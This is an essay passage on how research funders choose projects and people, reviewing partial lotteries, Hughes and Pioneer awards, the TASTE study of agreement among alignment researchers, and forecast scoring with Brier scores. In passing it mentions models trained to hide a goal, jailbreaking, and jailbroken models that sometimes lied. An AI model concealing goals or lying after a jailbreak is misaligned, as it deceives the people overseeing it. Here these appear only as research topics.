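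Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a partial lottery, in which reviewers draw up a shortlist and projects on it are funded at random. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues treated this as a randomised trial, comparing winners and losers among 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years. All of them had passed the same review, so the trial measures the effect of funding but doesn't test whether the reviewers shortlisted the right people. A sample of 88 is also too small to detect any but large effects on outcomes as uneven as citations.

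The British Academy began a similar trial for its small research grants in 2022. Its Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and a draw chooses among those that pass. The Academy says it wanted a simpler and more transparent system that was less work for assessors. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round covered by Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, and around 60% of applicants passed the quality check in each round. In a conference paper, Thomas, Barnett and Emond found that applications from Asian and British Asian researchers rose disproportionately after the switch.

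These results are about who applies, so they don't show whether a lottery funds better research than a panel would. A funder could test this by choosing half of its projects from the shortlist by score and half by lot, then comparing them some years later. Applicants in a partial lottery still have to state their reasons, because reviewers need them to decide who enters the draw.

### Panels compared with researchers' own judgment

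Panels are right only 54% of the time, but if they didn't choose projects, someone else would have to. Often that would be the researchers themselves, so panels' accuracy should be compared with theirs.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. In 2023, Su and colleagues asked people who had submitted several papers to a large AI conference to rank their own papers by quality, and 1,342 did. They then counted citations over 16 months for the papers they could trace. For each author, they compared citations between the papers the author ranked best and worst, and between those the reviewers rated best and worst.

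| | Average citations, best paper | Average citations, worst paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers, ranked by author | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted papers, ranked by reviewers' scores | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers, ranked by author | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected papers, ranked by reviewers' scores | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The authors seem to have done much better than the reviewers, but the comparison favours them. The conference based its decisions largely on reviewers' scores, so separating accepted from rejected papers narrows the range of those scores within each group much more than the range of the authors' rankings. The comparison of accepted papers also includes a paper with 979 citations that its authors ranked first and the reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. With 280 authors in that comparison, this paper shifts an average by roughly 3.5 citations, which is enough to account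 for the authors' whole advantage there.

Counting only the most cited papers avoids the first problem. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were an author's first choice, and 14 were the paper reviewers scored highest among an author's papers. Authors probably know at least as much as reviewers about which of their papers other people will cite.

This supports taste, but it concerns finished work. The authors had seen their results, which a researcher choosing a project has not. They also compared only their own papers, while a funder has to choose between applicants. The funder could still use what applicants know by asking each one to describe three possible projects and rank them. Each applicant can put only one project first, so no applicant can claim that all three are outstanding.

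The evidence supports using written proposals to screen out weak projects, but gives little reason to trust fine distinctions among the good ones. It doesn't show that researchers would choose better without review. When biologists chose for themselves which genes to study, they mostly chose familiar ones. A funder could fund people instead of ranking projects, but would then have to predict which people will choose well.

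### Citations as a measure of value

Nearly all of these tests measure a project's value by citations, which could be badly misleading in alignment. A paper that makes language models more capable may attract thousands of citations without improving safety, and few people may cite a careful negative result even if it saves other researchers years of work. Reviewers could become quite good at predicting citations without learning anything about which projects make AI safer.

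The patents that Li and Agha counted are a somewhat better model than citations, because they suggest that someone found a practical use for the research. Alignment funders could record whether AI developers adopted a method, or whether it still worked on the next generation of models. These measures are imperfect, but they are closer than citation counts to the second and third steps of the detector researcher's theory of impact.

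## Funding people instead of projects

Instead of ranking proposals, some funders choose a researcher, give her money for several years and trust her research taste to decide what to work on. American biomedical funders have done this for decades, so economists have been able to compare the results with those of ordinary project grants.

### How the grants differ

The best-known example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that appoints biomedical scientists as "investigators". The NIH has a smaller programme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which it began in 2004 after researchers complained that R01 grant applications, which require detailed plans and preliminary data, discouraged risky work. Many of them also thought that past innovations reliably predicted future ones. The table combines the current terms from the NIH with details from the science blog Nintil.

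| | NIH project grant (R01) | Hughes investigator | Pioneer Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Detailed plan for one project | CV and a broad summary of about 3,000 words | Evidence of creativity and a new research direction, with no preliminary data |
| Length | Usually 5 years | 7 years on paper, 16 at the median | Up to 5 years |
| Choice of topic | Mostly as proposed | Free | Free to change after the award |
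| Renewal | About 30% at first | Over 80%, with 2 years of funding for those who fail | None |

The contrast is less sharp in practice. R01 holders spend some of their money on ideas outside their proposals, and their reviewers may be swayed by an applicant's prestige. Hughes investigators still apply for R01s, because the institute doesn't cover all their costs. Nintil guesses that an NIH grant is 80% a bet on the project and 20% a bet on the person, while a Hughes appointment is 30% project and 70% person.

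The economist Pierre Azoulay told MIT News that the long horizon might matter because people branch out only if they have time to experiment, and a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". Hughes investigators seem to believe this about their first review, which they regard as rather lax. The second review does depend much more on performance than the first.

### The Hughes comparison

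In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute from 1993 to 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. The prizewinners are a sensible comparison group because committees much like the institute's had already selected them. But the Hughes scientists already had more than twice as many papers among the most-cited 1% when they were appointed.

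To correct for this, the economists gave more weight to the prizewinners who looked most like Hughes material. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from her career age, gender, degree, type of laboratory, NIH funding, and high-impact papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. By their preferred estimates, a Hughes appointment then had these effects:

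- Scientists published 39% more papers.
- They published 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%.
- They published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than their own least-cited work from before the appointment.

Their papers also used newer keywords, which changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited them.

Azoulay and colleagues treat the increase in flops as some evidence that the institute's scientists took more risks, since merely picking better scientists should have produced more hits without more failures. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The share of papers that were hits did rise, but the share that flopped hardly changed, because flops rose by 35% while papers of all kinds rose by 39%. Publishing more would be enough to explain the increase in flops.

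### What the comparison can't separate

The Hughes judges had information about the candidates that the economists lacked, such as what they learned in interviews, and the economists' model explains only 16% of the variation in who was appointed. Azoulay and colleagues admit that the judges may have spotted scientists who were about to branch out anyway. They reply that the two groups had been similar in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals citing them, and that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not put themselves forward. Nintil is unconvinced by the last point because a university that knows what the institute likes will nominate adventurous people.

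Nintil also noticed that the prizewinners published fewer top papers over the same period. The economists don't explain this decline, but luck could. Suppose both groups average one top paper a year before the appointment, the Hughes scientists because of their ability and some of the prizewinners because of a lucky run. If the Hughes scientists later average 1.2 and the prizewinners 0.8, the Hughes group is 50% ahead, although its own output rose by only 20%. Azoulay and colleagues also report an estimate less affected by trends that began before the appointment, which puts the gain in top papers at 43% instead of 96%.

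A gain of 43% would still be large, but it wouldn't show that freedom to choose problems was the cause, because Hughes investigators also got other advantages. They had roughly $1 million a year, a rule that they spend three quarters of their time on research, many years of near-certain support, and whatever advice came with the reviews. They probably attracted better students too, since they trained about five times as many future prizewinners per head as the comparison group did. If long funding caused most of the gain, a funder could get much the same benefit by giving someone seven years to carry out a written plan. To find out, it would have to give some researchers long grants for fixed topics and others short grants for topics of their choice.

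It is also unclear whether the model would work at a larger scale. The institute had about 250 investigators when Nintil wrote, and Azoulay doubts that the results would hold for a much larger group. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* credits the Hughes programme with 29 Nobel Prizes, but this is weak evidence for the model, because an institute that appoints people after their first big success will have some prizewinners even if its support makes no difference.

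### Pioneers and finalists

An evaluation of the Pioneer Award, which Nintil summarises, has a better comparison group. It compared 35 scientists who won the award from 2004 to 2006 with several other groups, including finalists who missed out. Ninety-four experts rated 1,923 papers for impact and innovation. Overall, the winners did about as well as Hughes investigators and better than the finalists, who did better than similar scientists with R01s. The winners already had slightly more citations than the finalists, so part of the gap between them may come from selection.

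The Pioneer award looks worse than ordinary grants per dollar. Each award cost about as much as two ordinary grants, and if the NIH had spent the money on randomly chosen R01s, it could have funded roughly twice as many papers, with more citations in total. Pioneers did produce more of the very highly cited papers, so someone who thinks a field advances through a few exceptional results could reasonably prefer the award. But the evaluators didn't calculate the cost per exceptional paper.

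Of 21 Pioneers interviewed earlier, seven had changed what they planned to research, and six thought their project had failed. About 80% of the unsuccessful applicants still pursued their idea at least in part, with other grants or none, and 24% pursued it completely.

### Judging a person

In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research created a natural experiment by splitting its main funding into two programmes. Reviewers for one focused on the proposed research. The other, the Foundation Grant, put more emphasis on the applicant's track record and lasted up to seven years, according to *Strategies to Prevent or Reduce Gender Bias in Peer Review*. According to the summary in *The status of academic interventional radiologists in Germany*, women did significantly worse than men when reviewers focused on the applicant, but not when they focused on the research. Applicants weren't assigned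 to the programmes at random, so this doesn't prove bias. But *Gender inequities in medical research funding is driving an exodus of women* describes a similar pattern in the Netherlands, where men got better marks for "quality of researcher" but not for "quality of proposal".

Without a written plan to judge, reviewers may fall back on their idea of what a brilliant scientist is like. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for over 20 years, thought personal impressions were useful. He told new staff to visit scientists at home and to sit smoking with fellowship candidates in their laboratories. He also described a man who was almost surely the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees, but who never bathed and swore so violently that most people refused to work with him. The man had no students and no job. Weaver told the story to show why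 funders should care about character, but it could as easily show what a field loses when they select for it.

Canada has since decided to end the Foundation Grant, partly because it distributed money unequally between men and women. Nintil could find no analysis of whether the grant had led to better science.

### Venture Research

The physicist Donald Braben went further than any of these programmes. From 1980 to 1990 he ran Venture Research for the oil company BP, which spent £20 million on about 30 researchers and small teams, according to RAND's *Venture Research*. Applicants sent in a page at most, or telephoned. Braben's team judged that about one proposal in ten might transform its subject, and invited those applicants for long conversations. One question was what they would do with infinite resources and freedom, according to Nintil's review of Braben's book *Scientific Freedom*.

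BP's board insisted on some peer review, so Braben let each researcher name one sympathetic expert, then did his best to persuade that expert to agree. Often the expert still wouldn't, but the board went ahead every time.

Braben's evidence is a set of success stories. The Harvard chemist Dudley Herschbach had found a surprisingly simple way to calculate the energy levels of electrons in atoms. Stevenson reports in *BP Pumps Money Into Unlikely Projects, From Plants To Lasers* that the US National Science Foundation turned him down three times and that BP funded him instead. Braben told *Times Higher Education* that he had also backed an application by a chemist named Seddon that a British research council had given its lowest possible rating.

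These cases show that ordinary review can reject good work, but not how often Braben was right. RAND based its summary on Braben's own books, and nobody seems to have tracked what happened to the applicants he rejected. Nintil looked up one project from 1989 to 1992 that Braben had called a milestone, "if not a revolution", in physics, and found that it was still almost unknown. Most of the others seem to have produced results, but confirming that would take an impartial assessment.

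Venture Research is also an odd example of trusting people without asking for reasons. Braben spared applicants the paperwork, but he questioned them in person for much longer than most panels spend on a proposal. Without a written record, an outsider can't tell whether he was responding to good arguments or to enthusiasm.

### Early luck

Funders who back people have to decide whom to trust, and they usually judge by past achievements. If a researcher's first success was partly luck, the funder may be rewarding luck, and the funding also makes a second success more likely.

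*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) measured this in the Netherlands, where recent PhDs compete for a €250,000 early-career grant. The funder ranks applicants by score and funds only those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, so the grant probably caused any later difference between them.

| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
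|---|---|---|
| Applied for the main mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won it | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won the early grant also received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who narrowly lost. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in papers or citations at the funding cutoff, so the early grant doesn't seem to have measurably improved the winners' science.

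Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Among those who applied, 25% of the narrow losers won (10 out of 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners (26 out of 59). If the winners had still applied more often but succeeded at the losers' rate, about 15% of them would have got the grant instead of 26%. The rest of the gap may have arisen because the first award impressed reviewers, or because winners had more time to write a good proposal.

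The effect is probably smaller elsewhere. Across 14 programmes from six funders in Europe and North America, 20% of applicants who narrowly won an early grant later won a bigger one, compared with 18% of those who narrowly missed out, a difference that could be due to chance. Early winners again applied more often, and reviewers didn't clearly favour them.

A defender of person-based funding can point out that the Dutch applicants submitted written proposals. Requiring a plan evidently doesn't stop luck from compounding, because reviewers also look at CVs. Some remedies are easy to adopt. Bol and colleagues suggest telling near-winners how close they came, and ask whether reviewers should see a list of earlier awards at all. But a funder who chooses people relies more on that list. The Hughes judges, for example, treated NIH grants as a sign that a candidate could manage a laboratory, so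 a scientist who narrowly missed an NIH grant could lose the Hughes appointment too.

### Choosing people in alignment

An alignment funder could copy the Hughes institute and look for researchers with one important paper that doesn't carry their supervisor's name. This would find capable people, but a good paper on today's models mostly shows tactical taste and skill at carrying out a project, while the grant would pay for strategic taste. The same mismatch can arise much earlier in a career. Perez, for example, picks collaborators mostly for their ability to get ideas working quickly, partly because he often sets the direction himself. If a funder later gives one of those collaborators five years of freedom based on that work, it will be relying on strategic taste, which neither Perez nor the funder selected for.

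Existing arrangements in alignment range from backing people to backing plans. Donors to MIRI's private research had little to judge except the people doing it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team exempts Jack Lindsey's group from its usual advice because of past success. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution falls in between, since Resolution's agent foundations team includes people known for earlier work but has also published its plan. The DeepMind team's own projects, which have North Stars and proxy tasks, are closest to a written plan.

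A funder unsure whom to trust could give many people short grants and renew the best. Nintil describes a mathematical model in which this produces the most breakthroughs, but objects that researchers won't propose slow, ambitious projects if they expect someone to stop them early. In alignment, the early signs would also be weak evidence of whether a problem was worth choosing.

Long grants could still help a funder learn whose judgment to trust. The funder could support a researcher for five years, let her change topics without approval, and ask only for a dated page of reasons each time. At renewal, the funder would have a record of how she chooses problems, which a list of publications doesn't provide.

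## Whether alignment researchers agree on which proposals are good

If experienced alignment researchers shared a tacit sense of quality, a funder who wants to rely on taste could ask almost any of them to pick out a good proposal. Researchers who share such a sense should tend to prefer the same proposals, even when they can't say why. An Anthropic study published in August 2026 tested this with ten researchers.

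### How the TASTE study worked

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether AI models can judge safety research, which first required human judgments for comparison. The team started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for four-month fellowship projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these projects, the team added some questions of its own, and the model then wrote new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of selection left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

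Four of the ten researchers judged the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs, spent an hour discussing their disagreements, and revised their scores. Each researcher therefore spent about ten minutes per proposal.

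To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with the pair she hadn't talked to. Suppose Ana discussed the proposals with Ben, while Chloe talked to Dan. If Ana prefers proposal X to proposal Y, they compare her preference with Chloe's and Dan's, leaving out ties. They don't compare it with Ben's, because his discussion with Ana may have led them to the same view. Two people who guessed would agree 50% of the time.

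| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than if they had guessed. Discussion did not raise overall agreement and may have lowered it slightly. Only the judgments that researchers still felt strongly about after discussion were clearly better than guessing, and these made up about a fifth of the comparisons.

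Agreement on confident judgments rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, but these figures rest on 70 and 58 comparisons, so the difference could easily be luck. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and her agreement rose only from 59% before discussion, counting judgments at any confidence level, to 62% after it. The researchers could also change their confidence ratings when they revised their scores, so a real rise could mean either that discussion improved their judgment or that they learned which of their judgments to doubt.

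### The 77% figure

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about it after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, most of which combined proposals written for different questions.

Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair. The team therefore randomly picked one score for each proposal, from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who supplied the preference, and checked which proposal scored higher. They estimated agreement at 77% on the 85 pairs that didn't tie. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

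These figures show that researchers often agree when one of them sees a large difference and is sure of it. But only 18 of 285 comparisons between proposals written for the same question met both conditions. The 77% agreement rate is also somewhat unreliable, because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those four proposals, agreement falls to about 70%.

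A funder could still use the result. If a reviewer is very confident that one proposal is much better than another, her opinion is worth more than several lukewarm scores. Grant reviewers, too, are better at screening out weak proposals than at ranking good ones.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause.

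| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
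| Other | 19% |

People could in principle have corrected more than a third of these disagreements with fairly little effort, by rereading the proposal, looking up a paper, or getting clearer text or instructions. Disagreements over empirical expectations are harder to resolve, but an experiment could test some of them. Experiments can't settle how to weigh novelty against tractability, though two people can at least find out that this is the source of their disagreement.

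In one discussion, a researcher ranked a proposal about jailbreaks first because it was the simplest and most basic step, a direct check of whether jailbreaking methods leave detectable traces. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing research in which jailbroken models sometimes lied. She hadn't seen any relevant papers. They agreed to disagree, but she became less confident that her choice was better and marked the two proposals as equivalent. A third person could look up the research he cited and decide how much novelty matters.

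This is good evidence that researchers who disagree about proposals can say more than that they feel differently. It is weaker evidence about what caused their preferences, since someone who disliked a proposal without being able to say why would probably have found a reason when her partner asked. Some of the disagreements listed as "other" may also come from differences in tacit judgment.

Discussion didn't raise agreement, which is puzzling if so many disagreements came from simple mistakes. Perhaps each pair corrected its misreadings but also drifted towards a view of its own, as the mock NIH panels did. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't help either. Agreement with the other pair was 57% for these averages, compared with 59% for the confident judgments they started from.

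People who disagree about a project may agree on whether an objection to it is sound. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, philosophy and other subjects, with ratings of how good each critique is. Four raters gave one critique of an argument for approval voting overall scores of 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35 out of 1. This is only one example, and the raters discussed large differences and sometimes revised their scores. But it suggests that a funder might get more agreement by asking reviewers about each step in a theory of impact than by asking whether they like the project.

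### Computer science and quantum research

Researchers outside alignment also show low agreement about proposals. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 comparisons of AI-written research ideas without knowing which system had written each idea. They were asked to judge overall quality by picking the idea they would rather spend time and resources developing. They agreed 56.8% of the time, while guessing would give about 50.6% under the study's rules for ties. In small pilots with four biologists and four physicists, agreement on overall quality was about 54% in both fields.

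Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and say this shows meaningful consensus. That is hard to reconcile with 56.8% agreement, which would correspond to an alpha of about 0.14 if there were no ties and each idea were equally likely to win.

But the judges did agree to some extent. Chen and colleagues used the votes to rank 24 AI systems, and the ranking hardly changed when they recalculated it from a random half of the judges (an average correlation of 0.98). Thousands of votes can reveal a preference too weak to show up reliably in any one comparison. Part of this preference may have been for detail, since longer proposals won 55.8% of comparisons between systems of similar rank.

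Experts also often disagree about how novel an idea is. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reanalyses experts' novelty scores for 98 research ideas. On a scale from 1 to 10, two experts gave the same score only 19.6% of the time, and their scores were 1.8 points apart on average.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports much higher agreement: two experts made the same choice on expected citation impact in 12 of 15 cases. Fifteen cases are too few to show much. The task may also have been easier, because the experts compared AI-written proposals, some from a fairly small model, with reference proposals, and these may have differed more in quality.

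Researchers who agree only about 50% of the time may be choosing almost at random, or they may have definite tastes that point in opposite directions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, give an example that looks more like opposite tastes. They turned papers on quantum algorithms back into proposals by removing the results, then asked seven quantum algorithms researchers to compare 25 pairs each. Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five, as we would expect if both had tossed coins. But after a program learned from one researcher's other 15 choices, it predicted eight of these ten correctly, up from four before, so that researcher's choices probably followed a pattern. For the other researcher, the program's score fell from seven to six.

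Fan and colleagues picked this case as an illustration and say seven people are too few to show how much taste varies across the field. Their overall results suggest considerable agreement. A general model with no information about the individual researchers scored 0.680 at predicting their choices, where 1 is perfect, and learning each person's preferences raised the score only to 0.693.

For a funder, it matters which explanation is right. If reviewers are choosing at random, she can get a better answer by adding reviewers or giving them more time. If they have stable but opposite tastes, more time won't make them agree, and the average score will depend on which reviewers she invites. She could find out by having the same reviewers score some of the proposals again six months later and checking whether their scores change.

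### Who the judges were and what they read

The ten researchers in the TASTE study had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. A defender of taste could fairly object that this is too little, and that people like Olah or Christiano might agree with each other much more often, but nobody has tested this. More experience would probably help tactical taste more than strategic taste. The researchers also sometimes judged proposals outside their specialities, and Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match people to narrower subjects.

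The proposals were also hard to tell apart. The same model wrote all of them, and the team had already discarded the ones that looked weakest. Nearly three quarters of the scores were 2 or 3. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts judging AI-written research reports agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality. This is range restriction again, and the researchers might agree far more often about a set of proposals that included some terrible ones.

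Human-written proposals may not have produced more agreement. In a side study, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to choose between paraphrased human proposals and the model's. The researchers preferred each about half the time and agreed with one another about half the time. This comparison had no discussion stage or confidence ratings, and rewriting the proposals in a similar style may have removed some of what made the human ones better.

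All the proposals were for short, empirical projects, so nobody had to choose between interpretability and agent foundations or decide whether a line of research was worth ten years of work. Researchers might agree more about such choices because the options differ more, or they might agree less because there is less evidence.

The results are a problem for both sides of the dispute over stated reasons. They give little support to the idea that alignment researchers share a quick, reliable sense of quality. Yet each proposal also stated a problem, a research question, a deliverable and an approach in writing, and the readers still disagreed. People who want researchers to state their reasons therefore can't promise a funder that reviewers will then agree on what to fund.

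### Agreement and accuracy

Low agreement doesn't mean that every judge is worthless. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two equally good judges each pick it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two judges who are each right 62% of the time would agree 53% of the time, which was the agreement rate in the TASTE study before discussion. Such judges do better than chance, and a majority vote of nine of them would be right more than three quarters of the time. In this calculation, no level of accuracy produces the 49% agreement seen after discussion, although the true agreement rate could well be a few points higher.

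High agreement can also be misleading, as it was when particle theorists expected the LHC to reveal new particles. Suppose nine out of ten researchers like a proposal because they expect a training technique to work on larger models, but the tenth has tried it on a larger model and seen it fail. Of the 45 possible pairs of researchers, 36 agree, so the agreement rate is 80% even though nine of the ten are wrong. A funder who looks only at the average score will approve the project, but she would probably reject it if she asked why the tenth researcher disagreed.

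The TASTE study's instructions may have made this problem worse, because they called for preferences "that an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". Someone who thought most of her colleagues were wrong about a proposal could reasonably have read this as a request to report their view instead of her own.

On 63 of the 92 final pairs, most of the researchers in the comparison group agreed with the person who had supplied the preference, and on 16 most of them disagreed. The benchmark grades AI models by counting that one person's choice as correct in every pair, and the best model matched 60% of the choices. Nobody knows who was right about the 16, because finding out would require carrying out the projects.

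## Scoring research judgment by its predictions

When two researchers disagree about a project, the surest way to learn who was right is to carry it out. This is expensive, but it also makes it possible to test taste without asking for an explanation. Before the work starts, a researcher writes down how likely she thinks certain results are. Afterwards, somebody compares her probabilities with what happened. The test works even if she can't state her reasons.

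The researcher has to define the results precisely enough that nobody can argue about them later. "By next December the detector will catch at least 80% of models trained to hide a goal, with false alarms on fewer than 5% of other models" can be scored, but "The detector will be useful" is too vague. Nanda already advises researchers to record their predictions and review them, and a numerical score makes the review harder to fudge.

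### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and take the average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. Suppose Ines and Tom each forecast whether five projects will reach a stated result.

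| Project | Ines | Tom | Reached the result? | Ines's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | No | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.118 | 0.164 |

Ines made the worst single mistake, on project 4, but did better overall because she was confident and right about the others.

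Forecasters get the best expected score by being honest. If Ines thinks an event has probability q but writes down p, she should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only if she writes what she believes. The second term comes from her uncertainty about the event, and she can't avoid it once she has agreed to answer the question.

The score also rewards more than calibration, the match between a forecaster's confidence and how often the forecasts come true. If Tom had written 40% for every project, he would have been perfectly calibrated, because two of the five succeeded. But his score would have been 0.24, and nobody could have used his forecasts to choose between the projects.

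### Why a few projects prove little

If project 2 had failed, Tom would have had the better score, 0.204 to Ines's 0.238. A single result can therefore reverse the ranking, even if Ines's five probabilities are exactly right. In that case, Tom would still get the better score whenever at least two projects turned out opposite to what she thought more likely, and the chance of that is about 22%.

With 50 projects in the same mix, the chance falls to about 2%. A researcher who starts a new project every two years would need a century to make 50 such forecasts about her own work. She might need more than 50, because real differences in skill are probably smaller than the difference between Tom and someone who knows the true probabilities.

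She could make several forecasts about each project, but they may all fail for the same reason. If models don't represent their goals in a simple way, as she assumes, five forecasts about her detector could all be wrong. It would be better for a group of researchers to forecast one another's projects. Ten people who each start one project a year would have 50 shared questions after five years, and nobody could raise their score by picking easy ones. But they would still learn nothing about the projects that nobody carried out.

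### How well people forecast research results

Economists have tested experts' forecasts on a fairly large scale. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) studied forecasts of an experiment that tried 15 ways of motivating people to work at a task, including several that paid them per unit of work. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Measures of effort, confidence and demonstrated ability predicted accuracy, but an expert's citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar settings were not correlated with it.

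Experts as a group made better forecasts than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the 15 treatments. This is discouraging for a funder, because choosing projects is mostly a matter of ranking them. However, the experiment was about what motivates people, which most non-experts know something about. Non-experts would presumably do much worse at ranking experiments on neural networks.

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large randomised experiments on policies ranging from psychotherapy to soft-skills training. When comparing two policies, only 65% of individual experts picked the more effective one.

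In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two jailbreaking methods, and wrote descriptions that left out the results. They asked 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics including alignment, to predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. Each prediction took about nine minutes. On 45 pairs, a majority vote of the five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

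Wen and colleagues also report the best researcher's score on each topic, which averages 60%. This isn't evidence of skill, because they picked those researchers by their results on the same questions. If five people answered nine questions by tossing coins, the best score would average about 69%. However, 45 pairs is a small sample, so the experts' true accuracy could easily be ten points higher than 48.9%.

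The researchers then trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search earlier papers. It got 29 of the same 45 pairs right (64.4%), against the experts' 22, a difference that could be luck. It also got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which is too high to be luck. Without the training, GPT-4.1 and other models of the time did no better than guessing.

The model's accuracy hardly changed when the older idea had won. This suggests it wasn't just picking the newer method, which usually wins in published papers. On 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and existing methods, it was right 63.6% of the time, which is encouraging but could still be luck.

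### How ratings change once the work is done

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared ratings of ideas before and after other people had carried them out. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues assigned them at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Reviewers then scored the papers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had thought of the idea.

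| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, before the work | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall, before the work | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after the work | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Before the projects were carried out, reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas. Afterwards, the human ideas scored slightly higher, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

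The early reviewers were not good forecasters. The average effectiveness score for human ideas barely changed, but the correlation between an idea's early and later scores was weak in most cases. Among AI ideas, those that had seemed most exciting even tended to be among the less exciting afterwards. Different people reviewed the ideas and the papers, so ordinary disagreement between reviewers must account for some of this, but it can't easily explain why scores fell so much further for AI ideas than for human ones.

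A better explanation is that the early reviewers often scored ideas on the assumption that they would work. One wrote that a project would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. The later reviewers saw weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Asking reviewers for a separate probability that the method will work would make that assumption explicit. The study is also a warning to funders who rely on written cases, since the AI ideas looked better in writing than they did once tested.

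### What tests of AI models count as taste

Several tests in 2026 measured the research taste of AI models, using quite different definitions. Jaffe and Sherburn define it as reaching a given score with less computing time. Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts on their TasteVal benchmark, and by this measure the leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting directly by giving models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, together with earlier results from the same run, and asking for the next score. Simply repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. The models have closed half of the gap between those two errors. When they made one model think for longer between experiments, it often started writing down numerical predictions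 and conditions for stopping. It also became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the estimate is uncertain enough that it may not have improved at all.

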